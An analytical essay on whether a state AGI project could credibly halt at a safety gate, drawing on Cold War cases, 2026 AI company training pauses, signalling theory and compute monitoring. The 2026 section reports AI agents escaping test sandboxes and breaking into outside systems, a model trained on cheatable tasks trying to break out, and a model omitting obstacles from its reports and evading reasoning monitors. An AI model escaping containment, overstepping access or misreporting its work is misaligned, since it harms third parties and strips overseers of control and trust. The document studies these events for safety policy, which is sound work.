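NASA had planned to launch the three men the following month, on the programme's first crewed flight. It was trying to meet Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and it believed the Soviet Union was trying to get there first. It stopped crewed flights anyway. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and replaced the pure oxygen used on the pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. NASA kept testing its rockets without crews, including the Saturn V in November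 1967. Astronauts flew again in October 1968, after a halt of about 20 months.

The Soviet Union pressed on when the Americans stopped. In April 1967 it launched Vladimir Komarov in the new Soyuz spacecraft, although all three attempts to test it without a crew had gone badly wrong. Komarov died when his parachutes failed, and the Soviets then suspended their own crewed flights for 18 months.

The United States therefore halted alone for less than three months, though NASA could not have known this when it stopped. It still won the race, landing astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. Several people who worked on Apollo later said that the programme might not have succeeded without the time they had after the fire to fix other faults. A halt can help the side that stops reach its goal sooner if carrying on would have led to a second accident.

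This case is the closest of the four to a state AGI project stopping at a safety gate. The leader stopped for its own safety, under a deadline, while a rival was still preparing to fly. It continued the work that didn't put a crew at risk.

NASA halted crewed Apollo flights only after three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire. Engineers had warned about fire in pure oxygen before the accident, and the programme had gone ahead. A safety gate requires leaders to act on that kind of warning. NASA also understood the problem well enough to redesign the spacecraft, but an AI project might halt without knowing whether anyone could solve the problem that had stopped it. A rival's unsafe AI could also harm the country that halted, while the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov's death on Soyuz 1 did no harm to Americans.

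### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who stopped, and why | What the rival did | Length of halt | Cost to the side that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Nobody; Truman thought the Soviets could build it | Built its own | None | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Soviet Union, for political gain and a possible treaty | Kept testing | Almost 19 months | Lost tests, but no loss of deterrence |
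| Biological weapons, from 1969 | United States, which saw little military use for them | Expanded its programme in secret | More than 50 years | Years of misjudging the threat |
| Crewed Apollo flights, 1967–68 | United States, to protect its crews | Flew once, lost a cosmonaut, then stopped | About 20 months | Delay, but it still won |

States halted alone when the weapon mattered little to them, as with biological weapons, or when the hazard fell on their own programme, as with Apollo. They also did so when they hoped for a political gain, as with the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in March 1958 and Gorbachev's later moratorium, though Gorbachev's large arsenal also made further tests less important.

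Truman saw none of the three reasons to halt in the case of the hydrogen bomb. He thought that the weapon mattered a great deal, that its dangers would fall mainly on enemy cities, and that holding back was politically riskier than going ahead. The advisers who wanted to stop thought the weapon mattered less, because they believed atomic bombs were enough. Whether a state halts may therefore depend on whose estimate of the technology's value its leader accepts.

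The leaders of a state AGI project would have reasons both for and against halting alone. They would probably think the technology mattered more than any of these weapons, which counts heavily against a halt. The hazard would fall on their own programme, as it did at NASA, but they would have to believe in it before an accident proved it. Halting could also bring a political gain, though Gorbachev's experience suggests that it would not by itself make the rival stop.

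These four cases prove little because they were chosen for being well known. The pattern was drawn from the same cases it is supposed to explain, and "political gain" is loose enough to cover almost any halt that a government announces. Other states may have quietly abandoned a dangerous project for different reasons, or ignored a warning and been lucky, and historians could easily miss both. In none of the four cases did a state give up something it believed would decide its survival while a rival kept working towards it.

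## What did AI companies' own halts in 2026 show?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training in 2026 while competitors carried on. These halts were far smaller than the one a state project might face at a safety gate, but they are the closest evidence available because the companies were building the same kind of technology and worried about losing control of it.

### The pledge and the letter

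In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the revised policy, Anthropic need not stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The original promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't keep similar commitments. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are "no hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

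The revision gives Anthropic the most freedom to continue when the race is close, which is also when developers in Tan's model are most tempted to deploy unsafe systems. If a state's safety gates depended on its lead in the same way, its rival would have little reason to expect it to halt near the end of a close race.

In June Anthropic called for a way for developers in several countries to pause together. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai summarised the reasoning. It wrote that a company that halted alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, so the leading laboratories would have to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

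More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, took a similar position in July. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be a trust dilemma, since stopping alone is the worst outcome in both.

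The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves. OpenAI had already stopped some of that work.

### OpenAI's summer halt

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon let them run code again under restrictions, then checked each job before letting it resume.

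OpenAI gave further details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

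OpenAI itself decided to stop and when to restart. It voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, Axios reported. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra, trained in its largest run yet on more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

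OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring it ran after the restart used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. OpenAI also expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This rule is similar to the emergency stop in Hastings-Woodhouse's design.

### Anthropic's partial halt

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment gave the models internet access by mistake.

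In mid-August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted this with OpenAI's halt. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had stopped using its higher-risk RL environments, the practice tasks in which a model trains, on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic was therefore probably in a partial halt while the press was describing OpenAI as the company that had stopped. If reporters who follow these companies daily could miss a halt, a foreign intelligence service might miss one inside a secret project.

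Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. It kept some high-risk environments off until staff could review them by hand, and others off until it had improved a detector for escape attempts. It had also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests.

One encouraging sign is that OpenAI's openness about an accident led its competitor Anthropic to look for the same fault, find a related one and stop some of its own work. The "US pause" plan, in which Washington shows Beijing evidence of danger, relies on a similar reaction. But Anthropic could confirm the problem in its own records, and it had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had invented the attack to slow it down.

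Anthropic had also interrupted its work in April, before any of these incidents. It was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating, and reinstated those only after fixing them. In a separate security drive that spring, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. These criteria were closer to a safety gate than the August halt was, although they applied to teams and not to a model's capabilities.

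Anthropic's research after the July incidents shows why a halt may need exceptions. To test whether faulty environments cause dangerous behaviour, the company trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly. A strict ban on training would have ruled out this useful safety test, just as a strict ban on nuclear experiments would have ruled out the small ones at Los Alamos.

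### The September halt and the shelved model

OpenAI's tighter security failed in September, within weeks of the large run's restart. An agent being trained in an environment that should have had no internet access reached the web and contacted another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This time OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that it resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began.

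During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. OpenAI repaired these and cut training off from the internet altogether. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it did not disclose the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have thought the halt was still in force. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

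Three days before the restart, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI didn't hold itself to the standard of a full safety case, which Hastings-Woodhouse expects would keep a project halted. It restarted because it thought it could contain its models, but it didn't claim that it could fully trust them.

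OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company did so because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

The replacement was not clearly safer than the model already on sale. OpenAI's report, which the AI commentator Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the replacement performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI relies partly on such monitors to contain its models, so even if restarting is safe with one model, it may not be safe with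 the next.

A company that shelves a product gives up sales, but a secret state project would have few products to sell. Its harder decision would be whether to stop using a model of doubtful safety in its own research. OpenAI stopped internal use of such a model for 11 days in September, which is a better precedent for a state than shelving a product.

### Anthropic's delay in November

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and protection for model weights than it had at the time, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For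 Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and for the first 14 days after training, it barred each new frontier model from research on making future models more capable.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Lifland estimates that a delay of this kind gains only two or three days. But Anthropic, unlike NASA in 1967, stopped before an accident forced it to.

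Outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A government announcing a halt in a secret project has no equivalent document for a rival to rely on.

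### What the companies lost

Competitors kept releasing models after OpenAI's halt began in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents, as Freedom Bunker reported.

Halting doesn't seem to have hurt either company much. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI postponed its share listing until 2027, but Bloomberg doesn't connect this with the halts. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, the largest in history according to UA.News. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning it publicised the pretraining delay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay. There is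 no good evidence that either company lost customers by halting, perhaps because both kept selling their existing models.

Anthropic may have lost more by holding back a finished model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos back from February to June. He offers such choices as proof that Anthropic puts its mission first. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it has had little choice.

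OpenAI halted RL twice, for 25 days in total. Even if it had stopped all scaling on those days, a competitor moving at 0.8 times its pace would have gained only 20 days on it. At the same relative pace, a rival would gain 9.6 months on a state that halted for a year. The companies therefore showed that they would accept losing a little time to competitors, but Anthropic's revised policy suggests that they might not accept losing much more.

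### What carries over to a state

The halts lasted about as long as the repairs took. Engineers can patch software, isolate computers and review training tasks within weeks. A state project might halt because its model had learned to deceive its testers, a problem that might have no known repair. It would then have to wait indefinitely or, as OpenAI did, contain a model it didn't fully trust and carry on.

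Losing to a competitor is also easier for a company to accept than for a state. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, OpenAI loses money and prestige, but the same laws and army still protect it. In the earlier formula, each company should therefore place a fairly high value (v) on a safe win by the other. A state would not have to worry about customers or share prices, but it might fear that a rival's win would end its independence. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

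Secrecy would weaken some of the pressures that made the companies stop. Hugging Face was an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack quiet. OpenAI's staff could also leave for a competitor. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have done so without the halt, according to Axios. Scientists in a secret project might see the same danger, but they would find it harder to leave and could not lawfully tell the public why.

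Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it while Google and OpenAI kept releasing models would be a harder test than any of the halts so far, because the company would give up more of its lead without knowing when it could resume.

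## How could a secret programme show that it had stopped?

A government that halted its AGI project at a safety gate would have to convince its rival of three things:

1. The work it has declared has stopped.
2. It has not moved that work somewhere else.
3. It stopped because of a real hazard, and not to trick the rival into slowing down.

Secrecy makes it harder for a state to show that its project has stopped training, that it has no other project, and that the hazard is real. A rival that never knew what the project was training can't tell when the training ends. The project may also keep running its existing models and doing safety research during a halt, so its data centres could use as much power as before. A government that hid one project could hide another, and a rival can hardly search a whole country for it. Only the project's own staff have seen the test results that point to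 the hazard, and their government would gain if the rival believed them and slowed down.

The reason for a halt matters even if the halt is real. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in March 1958, just after a large series of tests. An AGI project could similarly stop because it had completed a training run or was waiting for new chips, and call this caution. The rival would then expect it to start again when the chips arrived.

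Even a rival that thought each of the three claims 80% likely, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all three were true at only 51% (0.8³).

### What an announcement is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far a signal should change the rival's belief. Suppose the rival initially sees a 30% chance that the halt is real, and the state then announces the halt. Suppose also that 90% of sincere states would make such an announcement, but so would 60% of insincere ones.

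Out of 100 states in this position, 30 are sincere and 27 of them make the statement. The other 70 are insincere and 42 of them make it. So 27 of the 69 statements are true, and hearing one raises the rival's belief that the state is sincere only from 0.30 to 0.39.

Now suppose the state makes a sacrifice that 90% of sincere states would make but only 10% of insincere ones would. Then 27 sincere and seven insincere states make it, and the rival's belief that the state is sincere rises to 27/34, or 0.79. In the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10, 7, 3 and 0, a state should stop only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to stop. The rival would therefore keep racing after the statement but have reason to stop after the sacrifice.

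A very suspicious rival would need more evidence. If it started with a 0.1 belief that the state was sincere, the same act would raise that belief only to 0.5. The rival's belief would fall if it noticed that the state had not taken the act. Only three of the 30 sincere states hold back, compared with 63 of the 70 insincere ones, so a rival that started at 0.3 would drop to about 0.05.

Several less demanding acts can together be as convincing as one very demanding act. Two acts that 90% of sincere and 30% of insincere states would each take also raise the rival's belief that the state is sincere from 0.3 to 0.79, provided that faking one makes a state no more likely to fake the other. If exactly the same states take both, the second act adds nothing and the belief stays at 0.56. All these percentages are illustrative, and a real rival would have to guess them from what it knew about the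 other government.

### How Chinese analysts read an American call to stop

Beijing might well start with little belief that a rival's secret programme had stopped. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a June commentary by researchers at a Fudan University centre, examines Anthropic's proposal that developers in several countries pause together, with close attention to what the company stood to gain. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share listing on 1 June, published its proposal on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. It had asked competitors to stop without clearly promising to slow its own work by as much.

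The Fudan researchers also cite press reports that the US National Security Agency uses Anthropic's Mythos model, and that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the agency use the model and design offensive cyber operations. They warn that a pause based only on agreement among companies could become a "rhetorical tool in state competition".

They see hidden work as a serious problem too. They write that a company can say it has slowed down and carry on internally, and that governments' own research is hard to monitor. They point out that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, and take this as a sign that leading research is moving out of sight.

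The commentary is about a company's proposal, and the Fudan researchers who wrote it do not speak for the Chinese government. Much of the criticism they report comes from Americans, such as David Sacks. Anthropic has since stopped some of its own training, which partly answers the complaint that it wanted only others to slow down. But the commentary suggests what Chinese analysts would look for in an American halt: what Washington was giving up, what else it was doing at the time, and who would profit. Eight days after Anthropic's call, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and the researchers joked that perhaps the administration had read the proposal closely and decided to act.

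### What makes a signal costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for instance to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that will hurt them later if they break it, such as a public promise that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

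Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these two kinds of cost differ in when the state pays and in whether the amount depends on its later conduct. That leaves room for two more. Instalment costs fall due over time whether or not the state keeps its word. Reducible costs are ones the state pays now but can partly recover by keeping its word. Applied to a halt, the four look like this:

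| | Same cost whatever the state does next | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| State pays now | Sunk: dismantling a training cluster | Reducible: building a safety laboratory that pays off only if the halt continues |
| State pays later | Instalment: funding checks on its data centres for years | Tied hands: passing a law that punishes officials who resume scaling |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applied the same four kinds of signal to AI. It includes public commitments to test models as an example of tying hands, and tools that account for how data centres use their chips as an example of instalment costs.

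Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. For three of the four kinds, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, and only a cost of 10 helped. Reducible costs, the fourth kind, helped even when they were low. If governments react in the same way, small gestures towards a halt would mostly be wasted unless they also made the halt easier to keep.

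### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Quek's experiment was about threats, whereas a halt is meant to reassure. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one. A state that means its threat loses nothing by staking its reputation on it, because it doesn't expect to back down. But to show that it means to halt, a state usually has to give something up, which weakens it against other countries as well as the rival. Even a sincere state may therefore hold back from offering that reassurance.

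Suppose only 45% of sincere states and 5% of insincere ones would perform the costly act. Performing it would still raise the rival's belief that a state is sincere from 0.3 to 0.79. But more than half of sincere states would not perform it, and the rival's belief that they are sincere would fall to 0.2.

Tying hands also works less well. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. A president who promised to halt and then resumed scaling to stay ahead of China might lose little support at home. Allies could punish him, but only if they disliked the change and could manage without American protection. Fearon, whom Yoder quotes, adds that "leaders and circumstances change over time", so one leader's promise is weak evidence of what the next will do.

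Shifts in power are a further problem, because a rising state has good reason to seem cooperative until it is strong enough not to care. Others therefore discount its good behaviour. In an AI race, they would most doubt the laggard, which would benefit if the leader waited. A leader's halt should be easier to believe, because the leader is giving up ground. However, a leader that expected its next system to be decisive would also want to look harmless until the system was ready.

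The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more hopeful. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains his model, in which two states choose twice between cooperating and competing, with different stakes each time. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, as in a trust dilemma, while a hostile state prefers to exploit, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Both lose the same amount if they are exploited, but only the hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating. There is therefore always some level of first-round stakes at which a benign state will risk cooperating and a hostile one will not.

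With the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes's illustration, and a 0.3 chance that the other side is benign, the stakes of the first round have to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the second. Below that range, a hostile state will cooperate at first to exploit its victim later, and above it even a benign state will not dare to cooperate. When the chance is only 0.1, the range shrinks to 0.2–0.25, so distrustful states have to start with a small step and get the size of that step almost exactly right.

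A state can't start small at a safety gate, because the gate requires a full halt when the danger appears. For Kydd's method to work, the state would have to begin years earlier, perhaps by delaying a single training run and inviting its rival to do the same.

Yoder and Haynes tried the game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Costlier signals carried more information. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players still ended up in conflict 60–80% of the time, even with stakes in the middle of the range. Governments have more time and information than these players did, but they also have far more to lose by trusting the wrong rival.

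### What a halting state could do

The simplest step would be for the president to order the halt publicly. The order would reveal that the project had run into trouble, but it would be easy to fake, since a second, secret order could cancel it. A public order is similar to the statement in the Bayesian example.

A law would be more convincing. Congress would have to debate it, and a later president would inherit it, which partly answers Fearon's worry about changing leaders. But the law would not show that the project was obeying it. A Chinese law would be less convincing, because China's legislature and courts answer to the Communist Party and could not easily hold its leaders to a promise.

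If an hour on one chip is worth $2, leaving a cluster like GPT-6 Astra's, with 100,000 chips, idle for a year would cost about $1.75 billion. But the state could switch the chips back on in a day, and while they were idle it would be giving up the safety research that the halt was supposed to make time for.

Surrendering the chips, by destroying them or sending them to a neutral country, would be much harder to reverse. It would hurt an insincere state more than a sincere one, because the insincere state was planning to use them. But it would also remove the computing advantage that might let a leader recover its lead after a halt, and it would leave the state weaker against every other country. It would prove little about hidden chips, because if the rival did not know how many the state started with, it could not tell whether the state had given up most of them or a tenth.

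The state could also invite foreign visitors, as the Soviet Union did when it let American scientists set up seismic stations in 1986. A seismometer near a test site records explosions and little else. Visitors to a data centre would see rows of machines that look the same whatever they are computing. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can distinguish civilian fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. To learn what the chips were doing, visitors would need to examine the project's software and records, which are among its most valuable secrets.

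### How much access is too much?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this difficulty explains why arms control is so rare. As Katzke and Futerman summarise their argument, monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it puts the state in danger. An agreement is possible only if the monitored state can safely give its rival enough access to satisfy it. Otherwise, both states may prefer an arms race, even though it costs them more than an agreement that both kept.

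The records that would prove an AGI project had stopped training could also reveal its methods and how to break into its systems and steal the weights. This would be especially awkward for a state that halted alone, because it would be opening its own project while its rival's remained closed.

In a second paper, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two conditions that make the problem worse. In the first, military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, so inspectors need to see more. In the second, the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so whatever inspectors see reveals more secrets. AI in general meets both conditions. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would not, because it would need the very largest data centres, and nothing else would depend on the system before it existed. A state could also keep its training chips separate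 from those that run military AI.

Their argument applies better to a project that has shut down than to one that has halted. A halted project can still run its existing models, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies may rely on them. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use on machines that also handled military secrets. The state could separate training from use in advance, but only by building its data centres with a halt in mind. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

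They also think states would accept a good deal of exposure, because the alternative is a race that could destroy them. That is plausible for a government that shares their estimate of the danger. A government that thought the danger was small would refuse, and its rival could not tell whether it was protecting secrets or hiding a breakout.

### Showing why the project stopped

Even complete proof that the chips were idle would not show why they were idle. The evidence that the "US pause" plan calls for could show the reason, but the most convincing evidence would also reveal the most to Beijing. A written summary would reveal little, but Beijing would have to take it on trust. Recordings of the model at work would be more persuasive, but they could show what it can do and how its makers got it to do so. Sharing the model itself, with its training records, might convince Beijing, but it would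 also give away the US lead.

Beijing might suspect that the Americans had staged the failure. Anthropic's experiment with faulty training environments showed that researchers can produce alarming behaviour on purpose. To rule out staging, Beijing would need to see how the project had trained its model, the information the project would most want to protect.

A state could share evidence of a control failure more safely than evidence of a dangerous skill. Evidence that a model has learned to deceive its testers mainly describes a fault that nobody wants to copy, whereas evidence that it has found a way to shut down power grids may amount to instructions for doing so. In Tan's model, evidence of a control failure is also more likely to make a rival hold back.

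The safest thing to share may be a test that the rival can run on its own models. The rival would not have to trust the sender, much as Anthropic could check its own records after the Hugging Face attack. But a rival seven months behind might have no model advanced enough to fail the test. It could then conclude that the Americans were exaggerating, or that the fault was specific to American methods.

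A state could make its reasons for halting more believable by publishing its safety gates before it reached any of them. A halt that followed from a published rule would look less like a trick than a sudden one. But the rival would also learn from the rule which capabilities the project expected to develop.

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a government is more willing to reveal a secret military capability if it could replace that capability and the adversary could not easily counter it. By that reasoning, a project would be more willing to share failures from its older models than from its newest one, although the newest one is the reason for the halt. CSET adds that governments can choose how and through which channel to reveal something.

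### Should the halt be public?

A state could also halt and tell nobody, so that its rival had no news to prompt a sprint. If news of the halt would raise the rival's pace from 0.8 to 1.2 times the leader's former pace, a six-month lead would last five months with an announcement and 7.5 without one. But a rival that didn't know about the halt would think the race was still on and have no reason to stop. Complete secrecy therefore makes sense mainly against a rival that would keep racing whatever it heard.

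The US could tell China's leaders privately that it had halted, perhaps through the US–China incident channel. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites work by Shuhei Kurizaki on how states sometimes make threats in private to avoid stirring up the public in the country they are threatening. Similarly, if the US kept its halt private, Chinese leaders could stop too without seeming to follow an American order, and other countries would not learn that there was a lead to chase.

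A private message is weak evidence because it is so easy to send. Trager cites Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's well-known result that such messages can convey more when the interests of sender and receiver are closer. In a trust dilemma, the two sides' interests overlap, but not enough to rule out lying. In the earlier example, a state that had decided to race would get 7 points if its rival stopped and 3 if it didn't, so it too would say that it had halted. Reputation offers some protection. Anne Sartori, whom Trager also cites, argues that states keep their word to be believed later, and a government that lied through a crisis channel would damage it for the next emergency. That deterrent would be weak if the government expected superintelligence to make later bargaining unnecessary.

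A public halt would give more people the chance to catch a lie. Staff who knew that scaling had continued could reveal that their government had broken its word, and allies would notice too. The halt would also hurt the president politically from the first day, which gives the rival a reason to believe it. But every country would learn that the United States had built something alarming, and resuming openly would be more embarrassing, even if the project had solved the problem.

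The state could start with a private message, then make the halt public after giving the rival time to respond. The message would work better if both governments had already agreed what it should contain. CSET recommends that officials practise such signals in exercises and in talks with competitors. Routine contact could also help. War on the Rocks points out that when rivals are in the habit of sharing information voluntarily, a break from that habit can serve as an early warning. If Washington and Beijing had told each other about their largest training runs for several years, a sudden silence would at least be a reason to ask questions. But states can easily abandon such habits, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

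## Could mutual monitoring make a halt affordable?

A state risks much less by halting if it can see that its rival has stopped and would quickly notice if the rival restarted. It can then halt without trusting the rival, as long as it is confident of catching a breakout early enough to restart before the rival overtakes it.

### How fast monitoring has to work

In the earlier formula, a leader that halts for T months keeps a lead of L − sT, where L is its original lead and s is the rival's pace relative to the leader's former pace. If both states halt and the rival then cheats, the leader loses ground only until its own project is running again. T is then D + R, where D is the time it takes to detect the cheating and R is the time it takes to restart. The leader stays ahead if

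D + R < L/s,

because L/s is the time the cheat needs to draw level. The table applies this to a leader with a four-month lead.

| Case | D | R | s | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick detection | 2 months | 1 month | 1 | 1 month |
| Slow detection | 5 months | 1 month | 1 | None; the rival is 2 months ahead |
| Quick detection, but AI doubles the cheat's pace | 2 months | 1 month | 2 | None; the rival is 2 months ahead |
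| Quick detection, slow restart | 2 months | 8 months | 1 | None; the rival is 6 months ahead |

In the first case, the cheat gains three months on the leader in three months, but the leader is still a month ahead. If detection takes five months instead of two, the cheat gains six months and wins the race. An eight-month restart is plausible, since the United States took nearly that long to resume atmospheric nuclear tests in 1962.

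Average detection times can mislead. If monitors have a one-in-three chance of catching the cheat each month, they will take three months on average. But the leader in the first case has to catch the cheat within three months, and the chance of that is only about 70% (1 − (2/3)³). To be 95% sure of doing so in time, the monitors would need a 63% chance each month.

A state that is already behind can't meet the condition, because it has no lead to lose. If it starts four months behind and takes three months to respond, it ends up seven months behind. It can accept a halt only if a seven-month lead would not let its rival dominate it.

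Monitoring changes the payoffs as well as what each side believes. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that races while its rival stops gets 10, and the rival gets 0. Suppose quick detection cuts the racing state's payoff to 4 and raises the rival's to 2. Each state still gets 7 if both stop, so racing is no longer the best reply to a rival that stops. The game becomes a trust dilemma, in which a state should stop if it believes there is more than a one-in-four chance that its rival will too.

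None of this helps against a rival that openly continues, because monitoring would only confirm that it is racing. But a leader could halt for a trial period and watch whether the rival followed. If the leader needed two months to find out that the rival hadn't followed and one month to restart, it would lose three months of progress.

### Finding the sites and the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine which monitoring methods still work as the forbidden project gets smaller. Satellites are good at detecting large sites and don't need the rival's permission. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power) draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In a test they cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above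 ten megawatts but missed all four below that. At 1,000 H100s, the chillers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Investigators could check these one by one if the utilities cooperated, but there may be 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

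Neither method shows what the chips are doing, and a halted project may still be using its models heavily. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes looking for a rhythm in a site's total power, since chips that train a model together work in step. It also estimates what an operator would have to spend to hide the rhythm. But its data come from a mathematical model, so the method still needs a trial in a real data centre.

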